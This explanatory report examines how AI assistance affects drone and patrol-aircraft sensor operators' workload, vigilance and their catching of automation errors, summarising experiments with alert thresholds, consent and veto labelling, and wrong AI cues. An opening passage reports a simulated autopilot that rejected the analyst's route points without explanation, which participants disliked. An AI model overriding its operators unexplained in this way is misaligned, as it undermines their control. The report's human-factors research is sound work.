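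*Joint Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance Mission Collaboration with Autonomous Pilots*, a presentation by Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues about the same simulator, covers four versions of the automated pilot and 27 participants. Participants disliked the version that could reject the analyst's route points without giving a reason. Their clear favourite was the version that avoided danger while leaving them in charge of navigation. The researchers warned that their design limited comparisons between the versions, and the two accounts of the simulator may include some of the same people. Preferences also don't show which version finds more ships. But if an automated pilot must reject a route point, a short reason, such as "this point is inside a weapon range", would help the analyst decide where to place the next one.

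## Does AI assistance reduce the operator's workload?

Software on the patrol aircraft could now find marks, follow the boat, match ships to broadcasts and point the camera, but the operator would have to check alerts, confirm labels and monitor the software. Researchers have found lower workload with some kinds of help and no measurable change with others. The effect depends mainly on how many checks the software creates, how long each takes, and whether the operator still has to search for objects the software missed.

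### How researchers measure workload

People completing the NASA-TLX rate six things after a task: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they think they did. In the original version, they also pick which scale mattered more in each of the 15 possible pairs. The number of times they pick a scale becomes its weight. Many researchers skip this step and take a plain average of the six ratings.

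Suppose the operator in the boat search gives the following ratings, where 0 is the lightest load and 100 the heaviest.

| Scale | Rating | Times picked | Rating × times picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Time pressure | 90 | 4 | 360 |
| Effort | 70 | 3 | 210 |
| Frustration | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Poor performance | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The plain average is 53, but the weighted score is 1,080 / 15 = 72. One operator's ratings can therefore produce two scores 19 points apart, so comparing scores from studies that used different versions is risky.

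People usually fill in the workload questionnaire after the task is over, so a single rating can cover both ten quiet minutes and thirty very busy seconds. The rating also leaves out the effort that unnoticed problems would have required.

A secondary task is a small extra job, such as responding to the blinking light in Rabe and Hansman's camera experiments. It can show short peaks in workload, but it also adds to that workload, and a busy operator may ignore it.

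Eye and heart measurements can indicate workload without interrupting the operator. Pupils tend to widen with mental effort, and the intervals between heartbeats often become more regular. But pupils also react to light, so they would change when the operator switched from a bright daylight image to a dark thermal one. Worry, coffee and movement also affect the heartbeat. Researchers therefore often combine methods. *Human Machine Autonomy in Medical and Humanitarian Logistics* (2025) cites recent work on drone teams that used eye tracking alongside NASA-TLX.

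All these methods measure the operator's workload, but an operator with a light workload can still miss a target. A fair comparison also has to count what the operator found, missed and got wrong.

### A time budget for alerts

In the earlier example, detection software with a low alert threshold raised about 22 alerts an hour, of which 20 were false. Suppose the operator needs 90 seconds to turn the camera to each alert, zoom in and decide whether it is real. Checking all 22 then takes 33 minutes, or 55 percent of the hour. Three such feeds would need 99 minutes of checking every hour, or 165 percent of the operator's time.

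Even with one feed, the operator can fall behind, because alerts don't arrive evenly. If they arrive at random, and the operator handles them in order and spends exactly 90 seconds on each, the average wait before the operator starts on an alert is:

wait = 90 × *b* / (2 × (1 − *b*))

Here *b* is the share of the hour that the alerts fill.

| Alerts an hour | Share of the hour | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
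| 22 | 55% | 55 seconds |
| 28 | 70% | 1 minute 45 seconds |
| 36 | 90% | 6 minutes 45 seconds |

Going from 28 alerts to 36 adds less than a third to the work but almost quadruples the wait. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) reports that several studies found operators perform significantly worse when they are busy more than 70 percent of the time. One feed leaves the patrol aircraft's operator only nine minutes an hour for the radio, the radar settings and everything else before they reach that limit.

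To handle three feeds within the limit, the operator would have to check each alert in 38 seconds instead of 90. Software could help by turning the camera and zooming in before raising the alert. The designer could also use the high threshold from the earlier example, which produces 3.6 alerts an hour. Three feeds would then take 27 percent of the operator's time, but the software would miss more boats.

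These figures don't include time spent searching. Leaving the search to the software reduces an operator's workload, because 33 minutes of checking replace an hour of watching the radar. But the software adds 33 minutes of work if the operator also watches the unprocessed radar picture for missed boats.

### Four drones and four kinds of help

*Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) compared four ways of sharing one task. In a simulation, each participant supervised four drones that flew different routes and photographed people on the ground. The participant had to make sure that each person was correctly labelled as friendly, enemy or neutral, and then choose a route without enemies for a supply convoy.

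The software found and photographed people in every condition, even the one called "manual". Only the labelling changed.

- **Manual:** The participant chose and confirmed each label.
- **Advice:** The software suggested a label, but the participant still had to select one from a menu and confirm it.
- **Consent:** The software selected the label in the menu, and the participant confirmed or changed it.
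- **Veto:** The software selected and confirmed the label, and the participant could review and correct it afterwards.

This veto had no time limit. Because each label took effect at once, the researchers placed it at level 7 of the ten-level scale.

The software was about 92 percent reliable. In each mission it missed two of 26 targets and, when it was labelling, mislabelled two of the other 24. Forty-nine people completed the experiment. The researchers excluded two for limited English and six whose trust ratings or number of manual photographs were far from the average. The remaining 41 each worked in all four conditions, in varying order.

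| | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets correctly identified | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Stress (distress score) | 10.1 | 10.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| Participants who chose a wrong route | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Participants identified significantly more targets and reported significantly less workload and stress in the consent and veto conditions than in the manual and advice conditions. None of these measures differed reliably between manual and advice, or between consent and veto. There were too few wrong routes to rank the conditions on that measure.

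Advice gave participants the same information as consent but did not help. They still had to study the picture and pick the label themselves, and one said that advice "still feels like manual". Under consent, they could accept a correct label with a single confirmation, so some of the saving may have come from fewer steps on the screen and some from looking less carefully.

Participants were most likely to leave wrong labels uncorrected under veto, where they also found the fewest of the targets that the software had missed. If the performance score counted all 26 targets, a participant who did nothing under veto would have scored 22 out of 26, or 85 percent. The average of 88.5 percent would then mean that participants improved the result by only about one target per mission. For the patrol aircraft, consent looks like the better choice for labels, because it brought most of the reduction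 in workload and participants left fewer mistakes uncorrected.

The missions lasted only five minutes, after about ten minutes of self-paced training and a short practice mission. More than half the participants had no experience with drones, and only 17 percent had more than five hours. A trained operator might judge a picture faster and gain less from a pre-selected label. The experiment also didn't measure how much work the software saved by finding the targets, since no participant had to search without it.

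### Warnings during a wildfire

NASA researchers tested a different kind of help with more experienced people. In *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems*, Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues (2024) asked ten certified drone pilots to supervise four simulated drones mapping a wildfire. Each pilot flew two 15-minute missions with a software assistant and two without it. In one kind of mission, a drone's battery drained too fast, and in the other, the weather worsened for all four drones.

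The assistant showed the risk to the mission as a number from 0 to 100 and sent a message when the number changed. When the risk reached 50, the assistant recommended a response, such as sending a drone back to base. The pilot could carry out the recommendation, change it or do something else.

The pilots' workload scores averaged 20.9 with the assistant and 22.4 without it, a difference that was not significant. These scores came from seven-point ratings, so they do not show that the pilots worked less hard than the participants in Rebensky's experiment.

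The pilots' actions changed much more. All ten acted on both the battery problem and the weather with the assistant, but without it only two acted on the battery problem and five on the weather. The pilots who responded to the weather took 34 seconds on average with the assistant and 67 seconds without it.

The low workload scores without the assistant are not reassuring, because a pilot who hasn't noticed a failing battery has nothing extra to do. The pilots also rated their situation awareness almost the same in both conditions, at 27.3 and 27.4 out of 46, although most had missed the battery problem when they worked alone. On the patrol aircraft, an alert about a boat that the operator would have missed adds work but improves the search.

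The experiment was exploratory, and Dulchinos and colleagues reported no significant difference in objective performance overall. They scripted the warnings around real problems, so the pilots spent no time on false alarms. With 20 false alarms an hour, the workload result might have been reversed.

### Explanations and prompts

Explaining what the software is doing can help the operator decide whether to step in, but the operator has to read the explanation. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, 78 online workers each watched one recording, about 90 seconds long, of a drone search in which the software explained its actions. They reported higher workload when events happened at the same time.

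Every recording included explanations from the software, so the researchers could not separate the effort of reading them from the effort of following two events. The two recordings with the highest median workload allow a rough comparison. Workload was nearly the same with short explanations as with detailed ones, but 64 percent of viewers understood both events with the short explanations, compared with 48 percent with the detailed ones. Shortening the text seems to have made the situation clearer without making the task feel easier.

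Seven people with drone experience watched all five recordings but did not rate their workload. One of them said, "I only had time to read the event details for the purple drone". Neither group could control the drones. An operator who also had to steer a camera would have even less time to read.

In July 2026, Saha, Jagadeesha and colleagues reported lower workload with an assistant built on a vision-language model, a program that handles both pictures and text. In their study, *A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response*, seven participants monitored a simulated drone that was gathering information about casualties. They spent about five minutes with the standard displays alone and about five minutes with the assistant, which interpreted the mission and offered guidance and prompts.

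On a scale from 1 to 5, average ratings of mental demand fell from 2.29 to 1.43 with the assistant, effort from 2.43 to 1.43, and frustration from 2.86 to 1.86. With only seven participants, one very frustrated person can shift an average considerably, and one did rate frustration without the assistant close to 5. The participants also knew when they were getting help. Saha and colleagues did not test the differences for statistical significance or measure whether participants made better decisions, so the lower ratings could reflect useful help or less careful monitoring.

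### How many aircraft can one operator supervise?

If software reduces the work on each aircraft, an employer may want to give the operator more aircraft. Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, proposed a simple way to estimate how many robots one person can operate, and other researchers have applied it to aircraft. It uses the time a robot can work acceptably without attention, called neglect time, and the time the operator needs to put it right again, called interaction time:

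number of aircraft = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If an aircraft can fly for 60 seconds without attention and then needs 20 seconds of the operator's time, the estimate is 60 / 20 + 1 = 4 aircraft. While the first aircraft flies unattended for 60 seconds, the operator can give 20 seconds to each of three others.

But four aircraft at 20 seconds each would fill the whole 80-second cycle, leaving the operator no time to answer the radio. Under the 70 percent limit, the operator could work for 56 seconds of each cycle, which is enough for only two aircraft.

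*An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Nehme and Cummings, 2007) points out that the formula also assumes that aircraft never need help at the same time and that the operator always attends to the right one at once. In practice, an aircraft has to wait if the operator is busy with another or hasn't noticed the problem. Cummings and Mitchell add these waits to the interaction time. If an aircraft waits 10 seconds on average, the estimate becomes 60 / (20 + 10) + 1 = 3.

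Researchers used a simulation in which one person supervised four highly automated aircraft to test how the time aircraft spend waiting for the operator affects the number one person can manage. Including these waits lowered the estimated number by up to 67 percent, mostly because operators failed to notice that an aircraft needed them. The estimate still fell by 36 percent when the automation acted unless the operator vetoed it. The researchers regard even the lower estimates as upper limits, not predictions of what a crew can manage.

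Better automation raises the estimate only if the operator still notices problems in time. Suppose new software doubles the neglect time to 120 seconds. With the same 10-second wait, the estimate rises from three aircraft to five. But if the operator now looks at each aircraft less often and takes 40 seconds to notice a problem, the estimate is 120 / (20 + 40) + 1 = 3, the same as before the new software.

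The formula also doesn't fit a single aircraft with several sensors, because it assumes every task is alike. Nehme and Cummings note that different payloads on one vehicle bring different tasks. For the patrol aircraft, it makes more sense to work out the share of the operator's time that each sensor needs and add the shares. Illustrative figures for a quiet part of the search might look like this.

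| Sensor | Time it can be left | Time it then needs | Share of the operator's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | 80 seconds | 20 seconds | 20% |
| Camera | 30 seconds | 10 seconds | 25% |
| AIS receiver | 285 seconds | 15 seconds | 5% |
| All three | | | 50% |

People need a moment to reorient themselves when they move from a radar map to a camera picture. Without that delay, the operator could in theory just about handle the sensors of a second aircraft. If the delay is five seconds each time, the total for one aircraft rises to 64 percent, which would rule out a second aircraft and leave little time for the coordinator's calls.

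### Too little to do

With the high alert threshold, the detection software raises 3.6 alerts an hour. At 90 seconds each, these take up less than six minutes of the operator's hour. If the software also points the camera and follows the contacts, the operator may spend most of a ten-hour flight waiting. The average gap between alerts is about 17 minutes. If alerts arrive at random, roughly one gap in six lasts more than half an hour.

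People who watch for rare signals tend to detect fewer of them as time goes on, often within the first half hour, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Cummings and Mitchell note that situation awareness can also fall when workload is low, because the operator is bored. *Human Machine Autonomy in Medical and Humanitarian Logistics* cites research in which operators of more autonomous aircraft performed worse during long surveillance flights as they grew tired and lost interest, and other work that found lower situation awareness on long missions with few breaks.

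An idle operator can still find the job tiring. Staying ready for something that rarely happens takes effort, and the operator may rate the shift as frustrating even though the log shows almost no activity. A manager who looks only at the log might conclude that the operator could handle another aircraft.

The experiments on assistance provide little evidence about this problem because they were so short. Participants worked for five minutes at a time in Rebensky's drone study and the triage simulation, and for 15 minutes in the wildfire missions. Lower workload is probably welcome in a busy five-minute mission, but the same help could leave an operator unprepared for an important alert six hours into a quiet night flight.

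### Adjusting the automation during a flight

Adaptive automation is meant to deal with both problems by estimating the operator's workload and changing the level of automation to match. During a quiet hour, the software on the patrol aircraft might let the operator choose where to point the camera, then take over that decision when alerts pile up.

Saget, Legras and Coppin (2008), in *Cooperative Interface for a Swarm of UAVs*, described an early design of this kind for one operator and about a dozen small drones guarding an airbase. The system would estimate workload from recent events, with four levels:

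1. The operator has sent no commands to the drones.
2. The operator has sent at least one command in the last few minutes.
3. There has been one alarm in the last few minutes.
4. There have been several alarms in the last few minutes.

Saget and colleagues proposed an interface that would leave more of the communication to the operator when workload was low, partly to prevent boredom. In a crisis, the interface would do more itself, such as working out what an unclear command meant. They did not test the design on operators.

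The workload estimate can be wrong. An operator who spends five minutes studying a faint shape in the thermal picture sends no commands and may receive no alarms. A system that counted only commands and alarms would rate that operator's workload at the lowest level and might add more work. Eye and heart measures could help, but switching from a daylight picture to a thermal one could affect them in the same way as a change in effort.

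Labelling can also switch back and forth between the operator and the software. Suppose the software takes over labelling whenever the operator is busy more than 70 percent of the time, and labelling takes up 20 percent of the operator's time. An operator at 75 percent drops to 55, so the software hands the labelling back, and the operator returns to 75. The designer can prevent this by having the software hand labelling back only when the operator is below 45 percent, which keeps the operator below 65 percent after taking it back.

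Every change in how tasks are divided between the operator and the software also creates work. The operator has to notice the change, remember who now does what, and catch up on anything the software did in the meantime. An operator who misses the change may wait for the software to label a contact when that task is now the operator's.

The software may also take over the camera at a bad time. Workload is likely to be highest just after the camera has found a probable boat, when the coordinator is asking questions and the hull is slipping behind the swell. If the software takes over then, it may point the camera away from the boat. Even if it doesn't, the operator may lose track of the situation when understanding it matters most.

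The operator could decide when to change the level instead. This avoids surprises, but an overloaded operator may be too busy to ask for help, and a bored one may not realise that their attention has slipped. If the software proposed each change and waited for consent, the operator would have another request to answer each time.

A crew could settle most of this before take-off. For example, they might let the software take over matching ships to AIS broadcasts whenever more than three alerts are waiting, but never let it take over the reports or a camera that is keeping a probable boat in view. The display would show each change, and the operator could reverse it with one button. Rebensky and colleagues suggested a similar system that switches between advice and consent as workload rises and falls, but they did not test it. A useful test would have to last a whole shift, include long quiet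 periods and sudden busy ones, and record missed boats as well as workload ratings.

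## Do operators catch the AI's mistakes?

Consent and veto both depend on the operator noticing the software's mistakes. In the drone-labelling experiment by Rebensky and colleagues, participants left more wrong labels uncorrected when the software had already confirmed them. How many mistakes operators catch also depends on the kind of mistake, how often the software makes it, and whether the operators form their own view first.

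### Following, overlooking and rejecting

If the software labels a buoy "small boat" and the operator reports it to the rescue centre without zooming in, the operator has acted on a wrong output, which psychologists call an error of commission. If the software mistakes a fibreglass hull for a wave and the operator marks that water as empty because no alert came, that is an error of omission.

Both can be automation bias, which means following a machine's output, or its lack of output, when the available evidence should have led to a different judgement. If neither the radar nor the camera showed any trace of the boat, an operator who reports nothing has missed it but has not shown automation bias.

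Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, in which a person rejects software that is right or more reliable than their own judgement. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the US warship Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

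Operators who catch more of the software's mistakes can also overrule more of its correct labels. Suppose the software labels 100 contacts and gets 90 right. An operator who accepts every label ends up with 90 correct. An operator who corrects five of the ten wrong labels but also overrules ten of the right ones ends up with 85.

### Why people check reliable software less

The more accurate the software is, the less often a check finds a mistake. If each check takes 30 seconds and one label in ten is wrong, the operator finds a mistake about every five minutes. If one in a hundred is wrong, it takes about 50 minutes, and at one in a thousand it takes more than eight hours. It may be sensible to stop checking during a busy shift, but the operator could then miss the boat they are searching for because the software labeled it wrongly.

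Kahn and colleagues quote a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people in experiments made more automation-bias errors with software that was always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a favourable attitude to AI. Operators will therefore probably correct more wrong labels if they can do it with one click than if they have to open a menu.

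Professionals may do better than these participants. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in another four. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task. The evidence for the bias was much weaker when experts did tasks close to their real work, as they did in all four studies that found no bias. Sensor operators are experts doing their own job, so they may be less prone to it, but they may also have to work for ten hours at a time.

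People do not necessarily grow more trusting as a shift goes on. In a simulation of surveillance with several drones, Wohleber et al. (2019) found that participants depended on the automation less over time. Evidence about time pressure is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper about software for examining tissue samples, cites some research in which hurried people relied on automation more and other research in which they relied on it less.

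### False alarms and misses change different habits

Researchers distinguish compliance, which is how an operator responds when an alert sounds, from reliance, which is how the operator behaves when the software is silent. False alarms should reduce compliance, because people learn to answer alerts slowly or ignore them. Misses should reduce reliance, because people start watching the raw data themselves and neglect their other work.

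In the boat search, it would make sense for the operator to judge alerts separately from the absence of alerts. At the low alert threshold from the earlier example, only 9 percent of alerts are real, so the operator has good reason to doubt the next one. But fewer than one in 10,000 of the objects that raise no alert is a boat, so the operator has almost no reason to doubt the AI when it raises no alert.

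People do not fully separate compliance from reliance. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) had 32 students use a joystick to keep a drifting target under control while also pressing a key whenever a hard-to-read gauge left its safe range. One group worked without help, a second had a spoken alert that was always right, and the other two had alerts that were right in only 60 percent of trials. Each student completed 80 scored trials, and the gauge left its safe range in half of them.

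| | Alert prone to false alarms | Alert prone to misses |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures that raised an alert | 40 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Safe trials that raised an alert | 32 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Students followed a correct alert | 93% | 100% |
| Students followed a false alarm | 35% | No false alarms |
| Students overlooked a failure that raised no alert | No misses | 5% |
| Students reported a failure in a safe, silent trial | 8% | 18% |
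| Correct answers overall, calculated from these rates | 82% | 89% |

Students whose alert gave many false alarms were significantly worse at telling failures from safe readings than students whose alert missed many failures or students with no help. They also steered less accurately than students with the perfect alert, even when no alert was sounding. They had apparently started to watch the gauge during silent periods too, so the false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance. The misses mainly reduced reliance.

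Earlier drone simulations provided weaker evidence for the same pattern. In *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, Dixon and Wickens had participants fly a simulated aircraft, search for targets and monitor its gauges. Misses affected only reliance, while false alarms appeared to affect both reliance and compliance. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues added eye tracking and found that frequent false alarms made pilots look more at the gauges and less at their other tasks.

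In *Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Wickens, Dixon and Johnson (2006) studied a task closer to a sensor operator's work, in which the software and the operator both looked for military targets. Dixon and colleagues reported that in an experiment of this kind, false alarms disrupted the operator's other task at least as much as misses did.

The students coped better with misses than with false alarms, and overlooked only 5 percent of the failures the system missed, but this may not make a high alert threshold safer at sea. The students knew in advance which kind of error to expect, and the screen showed them after every trial whether they had been right. A crew at sea gets no such signal after a miss, and an operator who never learns of a miss has no reason to start looking for the next one.

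### Is 70 percent reliable enough?

In 2007 Wickens and Dixon pooled the results of earlier experiments and estimated that people tended to do worse with an aid than without it when the aid was right less than about 70 percent of the time. A single limit may be too simple, because *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* suggests that how much people depend on an aid also varies with how obvious its errors are.

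Other experiments are compatible with a limit in that region but do not show exactly where it is. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley tested aids that were 60, 85 or 96 percent reliable. The two more reliable aids helped people tell signals from noise. The gauge experiment compared two alerts that were both 60 percent reliable. Students did worse with the alert prone to false alarms than with no help, while the alert prone to misses made no significant difference.

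A larger problem is deciding what to count. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, looked for an acceptable accuracy for software that predicts conflicts between aircraft. It found that the same software could appear very accurate or very inaccurate, depending on the method of analysis. At the low threshold, the boat-detection software would also easily pass a 70 percent test if the test measured overall accuracy or the share of boats that raise an alert, but it would fail badly if the test measured the share of alerts that are real.

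The laboratory figure also comes from tasks in which the event operators must detect is common, such as a gauge that fails in half of all trials. A coast guard would learn more by having crews search the same recordings of the sea with and without the software, and counting the boats they find.

### Cadets, civilians and wrong advice

Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's military academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. The public group included only people aged 25 or under who had attended university, to match the cadets. Each participant saw ten pictures of aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds per picture to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether the aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary.

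After most answers, participants saw advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing, and made the advice right or wrong at random. Participants could then keep or change their answer.

The main comparison used trials with AI advice from the five easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to check the advice. Across all these trials, including those where the advice was right, members of the public switched to a wrong answer 9.0 percent of the time and cadets 3.9 percent. When the advice was wrong, the estimated chance of switching to it was 18.2 percent for the public (95 percent range 15.0 to 21.3) and 8.3 percent for cadets (4.4 to 12.1), after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI. The ranges do not overlap, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

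The two groups were counted as rejecting correct advice about equally often, in 45.1 and 44.4 percent of trials. Kahn and colleagues' conclusion that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias is doubtful, because they counted everyone who did not switch after correct advice as having rejected it. That seems to include people whose first answer was already right. The public's figure covers 1,592 trials, close to the 1,560 (702 × 5 × 4/9) expected from all the easier rounds with AI advice.

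Cadets also paid more attention than the public to how well tested the adviser was. They changed 8.5 percent of their answers when the adviser had been extensively tested and 4.6 percent when testing was still under way, while the public changed 11.7 and 11.4 percent. Whether the adviser was an algorithm or a person made no significant difference to either group.

The survey took about 12 minutes, used still pictures, and had no consequences for wrong answers. The cadets were future officers, not sensor operators. They took the survey in 2025, while the public took it in 2022, before AI chatbots became common. They also identified 77 percent of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52 percent for the public. The result may reflect their training, but it could also reflect who gets into West Point or what people had learned about AI by 2025. Because participants could revise an answer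 only after receiving advice, the survey did not test errors of omission.

### Eight people and one wrong cue

Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception*, used a virtual drone flight to test whether having more people look at the same contact protects against the AI's mistakes. They recruited 20 people and analysed the data from 17. Participants wore headsets, watched objects appear on the ground and had 2.5 seconds to decide whether each object was a target. Software marked the objects it classified as targets in red and the rest in blue. Participants knew that the software could be wrong. In the high-workload blocks, dim light made the objects harder to see.

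Participants worked alone. The researchers then combined their recorded answers into all 24,310 possible teams of eight and worked out how each team would have voted. Under high workload, the majority was right 99.0 percent of the time when the cue was correct and 42.6 percent when it was wrong. The average individual was right 43.5 percent of the time when the cue was wrong.

Baker and colleagues do not state how often the cue was wrong, but their results imply a rate. Over all the high-workload trials, the eight-person majority was right 89.35 percent of the time. If *w* is the share of wrong cues:

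99.0 × (1 − *w*) + 42.65 × *w* = 89.35

*w* = 0.17

About one cue in six was therefore wrong, so participants had good reason to follow the colour most of the time.

A majority vote strengthens whichever answer most people lean towards. The table shows what would happen if everyone judged independently and a coin toss settled ties.

| Chance that each person is right | One person | Majority of three | Majority of eight |
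|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 43.5% | 43.5% | 40% | 36% |

Once a cue has pushed people's accuracy below 50 percent, adding voters makes the result worse. The simulated teams did slightly better than 36 percent because their members had seen the same colour on the same object and so tended to be right or wrong together. Eight people who follow one cue add little evidence to it, just as a radar report adds little when another ship sends it back.

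Voting works well when the voters haven't all seen the same wrong cue. *Decoding Decision Correctness from EEG Under High Cognitive Workload in Virtual Reality* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026) analysed 23 people in a similar task without AI advice. Individuals were right 78 percent of the time in dim light, and simulated votes of 16 people were right at least 94 percent of the time. A second person on the patrol aircraft would therefore help most by judging the camera picture before seeing the software's label.

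Asking people how sure they are is a weaker safeguard. In the 2025 experiment, participants who felt very confident under a wrong cue were right only about 58 percent of the time. The researchers also tried to predict the right answer from brain signals recorded before each response. Under wrong cues, votes based on these signals were 68.3 percent correct, well above the majority vote but below the 82.6 percent of the best individual in each team. The researchers calculated the 68.3 percent figure afterwards from recordings, and they apparently applied each person's program to some of the trials it had learned from, so a live system might do worse.

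Members of the simulated teams also never talked to each other. In a real control room, one person who spots a buoy can tell the others, although a confident colleague can also spread a mistake.

### Does a later cue help?

Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026), in *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, used the same kind of task to compare an instant cue with one that arrived 0.9 to 1.6 seconds after the object was marked. When the cue was wrong, individuals were right 50.2 percent of the time with the instant cue and 61.1 percent with the delayed one. Simulated teams of eight were right 74.15 percent of the time with the instant cue and 100 percent with the delayed one. The teams decided by votes that gave more weight to faster answers, so their results are not comparable with those of the plain majority votes in the 2025 experiment.

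The experiment changed both the cue's timing and its reliability, which was 78 percent for the instant cue and 90 percent for the delayed one. The delay may have given people time to form their own view, but some may have answered before the delayed cue appeared. In the similar task without AI advice, people took 1.4 seconds on average to answer in dim light.

The perfect team score is based on few objects. Participants saw 150 objects with each kind of cue, and a 90 percent reliable cue would be wrong for about 15 of them. The analysis for each experiment included 17 people, with the same reported average age and number of women, so the second experiment may not have tested a new group.

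### Taking over after a failure

Once operators notice a failure, they still have to work out what is true and correct the error. Suppose the tracker jumps from the missing boat to a tree trunk while the operator is studying the radar. The boat drifts at half a metre per second in a direction the operator no longer knows.

| Time before the operator starts looking | How far the boat may have drifted | Picture width needed | Length of the hull in the picture |
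|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 30 m | 60 m | 256 pixels |
| 4 minutes | 120 m | 240 m | 64 pixels |
| 20 minutes | 600 m | 1,200 m | 13 pixels |

An operator who notices the jump after a minute can find the boat by zooming out slightly, but after 20 minutes the operator has to search again for a small smear in the dark. An operator who has lost situation awareness also needs time to work out when the jump happened and which recorded positions are false.

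Many researchers expect operators to recover less well from automation failures as automation increases. Some call this the "lumberjack effect", because taller trees fall further. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, the 1999 experiment on intermediate levels of automation, offers some support. Thirty people ran a simulation in which the automation sometimes failed, and they recovered less well if it had been carrying out the actions for them. But their situation awareness was higher when the computer chose what to do, so more automation did not always mean less awareness.

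Jamieson and Skraaning did not find the expected trade-off among licensed operators in a realistic nuclear power plant simulator. Those operators had detailed displays and years of training, which may have helped them keep up with the automation. It is unknown whether drone crews are more like these operators or more like laboratory volunteers.

A fair comparison should also count how often each arrangement fails. Suppose an operator who steers the camera by hand loses the boat six times in a night and takes a minute to find it again each time, while automatic tracking loses it once, for five minutes. Automatic tracking leaves the boat unwatched for one minute less in total, but the boat can drift 150 metres during the five-minute gap, compared with 30 metres in each one-minute gap. The longer gap may be worse at night, because the operator might never find the boat again. A tracker that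 sounds an alert as soon as its match becomes doubtful would shorten the gap without giving up the automation.

### Judging before seeing the answer

Operators who commit to an answer before seeing the software's have something to compare it with. The results for the delayed cue fit this idea but do not prove it, for the reasons above. The survey by Kahn and colleagues does not settle it either, because every participant judged first. Some participants still switched from a right answer to a wrong one after bad advice, so judging first does not always prevent this error.

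Using the method to check labels would take the operator about two minutes an hour, assuming 22 alerts an hour and six extra seconds for each. It would not catch objects that raised no alert. To find those, the operator would have to search some of the radar picture with the software's marks hidden. Doing this for five minutes of every hour would check a twelfth of the search time.

### Showing uncertainty and explaining the answer

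The cadets responded to how well tested the adviser was, which suggests that people can use information about reliability. Laboratory results on showing uncertainty for each decision are less encouraging. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants saw an accurate aid's answer and an estimate of its certainty, but made so little use of the aid that they gained much less from it than pairs of people gained from working together. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* compared aid output shown as raw signal levels, confidence ratings, likelihood ratios and verbal descriptions. The aid improved performance, but people used it inefficiently in every format.

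These experiments used simple tasks in which people decided whether a signal was present. An operator with a camera can also take another look when a score is doubtful. Showing uncertainty may therefore help operators more in deciding what to check than in deciding what is there, but the experiments did not test that.

Explanations can make people more willing to accept the software's mistakes. The evidence comes from a different task, checking alerts about cyberattacks on drone networks after the event. In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (August 2026), Nguyen, Xuan and colleagues divided 57 people with some experience of AI into three equal groups. One group saw only the software's verdict, another could explore explanations on a dashboard, and the third could ask a chatbot about them. Everyone judged 20 alerts, and the software was wrong on six.

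| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the software | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Kept a right first answer when the software was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Correct decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Explanations raised accuracy, but the two groups that received them barely beat the 70 percent (14 out of 20) that someone would have scored by always agreeing with the software. People gained mainly by accepting more of its correct verdicts, and they also gave up many of their own right answers. If the software had been wrong more often, the same behaviour could have lowered their accuracy.

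Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the chatbot's fluent answers discouraged people from checking the data. A sensor operator judges pictures instead of network traffic, and might spot a wrong explanation more easily. The result is still a reason to prefer explanations that point to evidence, such as the two warm shapes in the thermal picture, over a persuasive paragraph. Nguyen and colleagues also recommend making people stop and think before they accept an answer, but they did not test this.

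### Planted errors and training

Supervisors could insert known mistakes into the software's output to see whether the operator catches them. Airport X-ray machines similarly add images of weapons to pictures of real bags. There appears to be no published test of this with drone sensor operators, so the evidence for it is indirect. People made fewer automation-bias errors when the software's accuracy varied, and the students who expected misses caught nearly all of them.

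Planting errors in live flights could also do harm. A false boat during a rescue would waste camera time, and frequent fake alerts might teach the operator to ignore real ones. Testing on recorded flights would avoid this harm, but operators who know they are being tested may look more carefully than usual. Supervisors would also need many planted errors to measure an operator's skill. If an operator catches eight out of ten, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44 to 97 percent.

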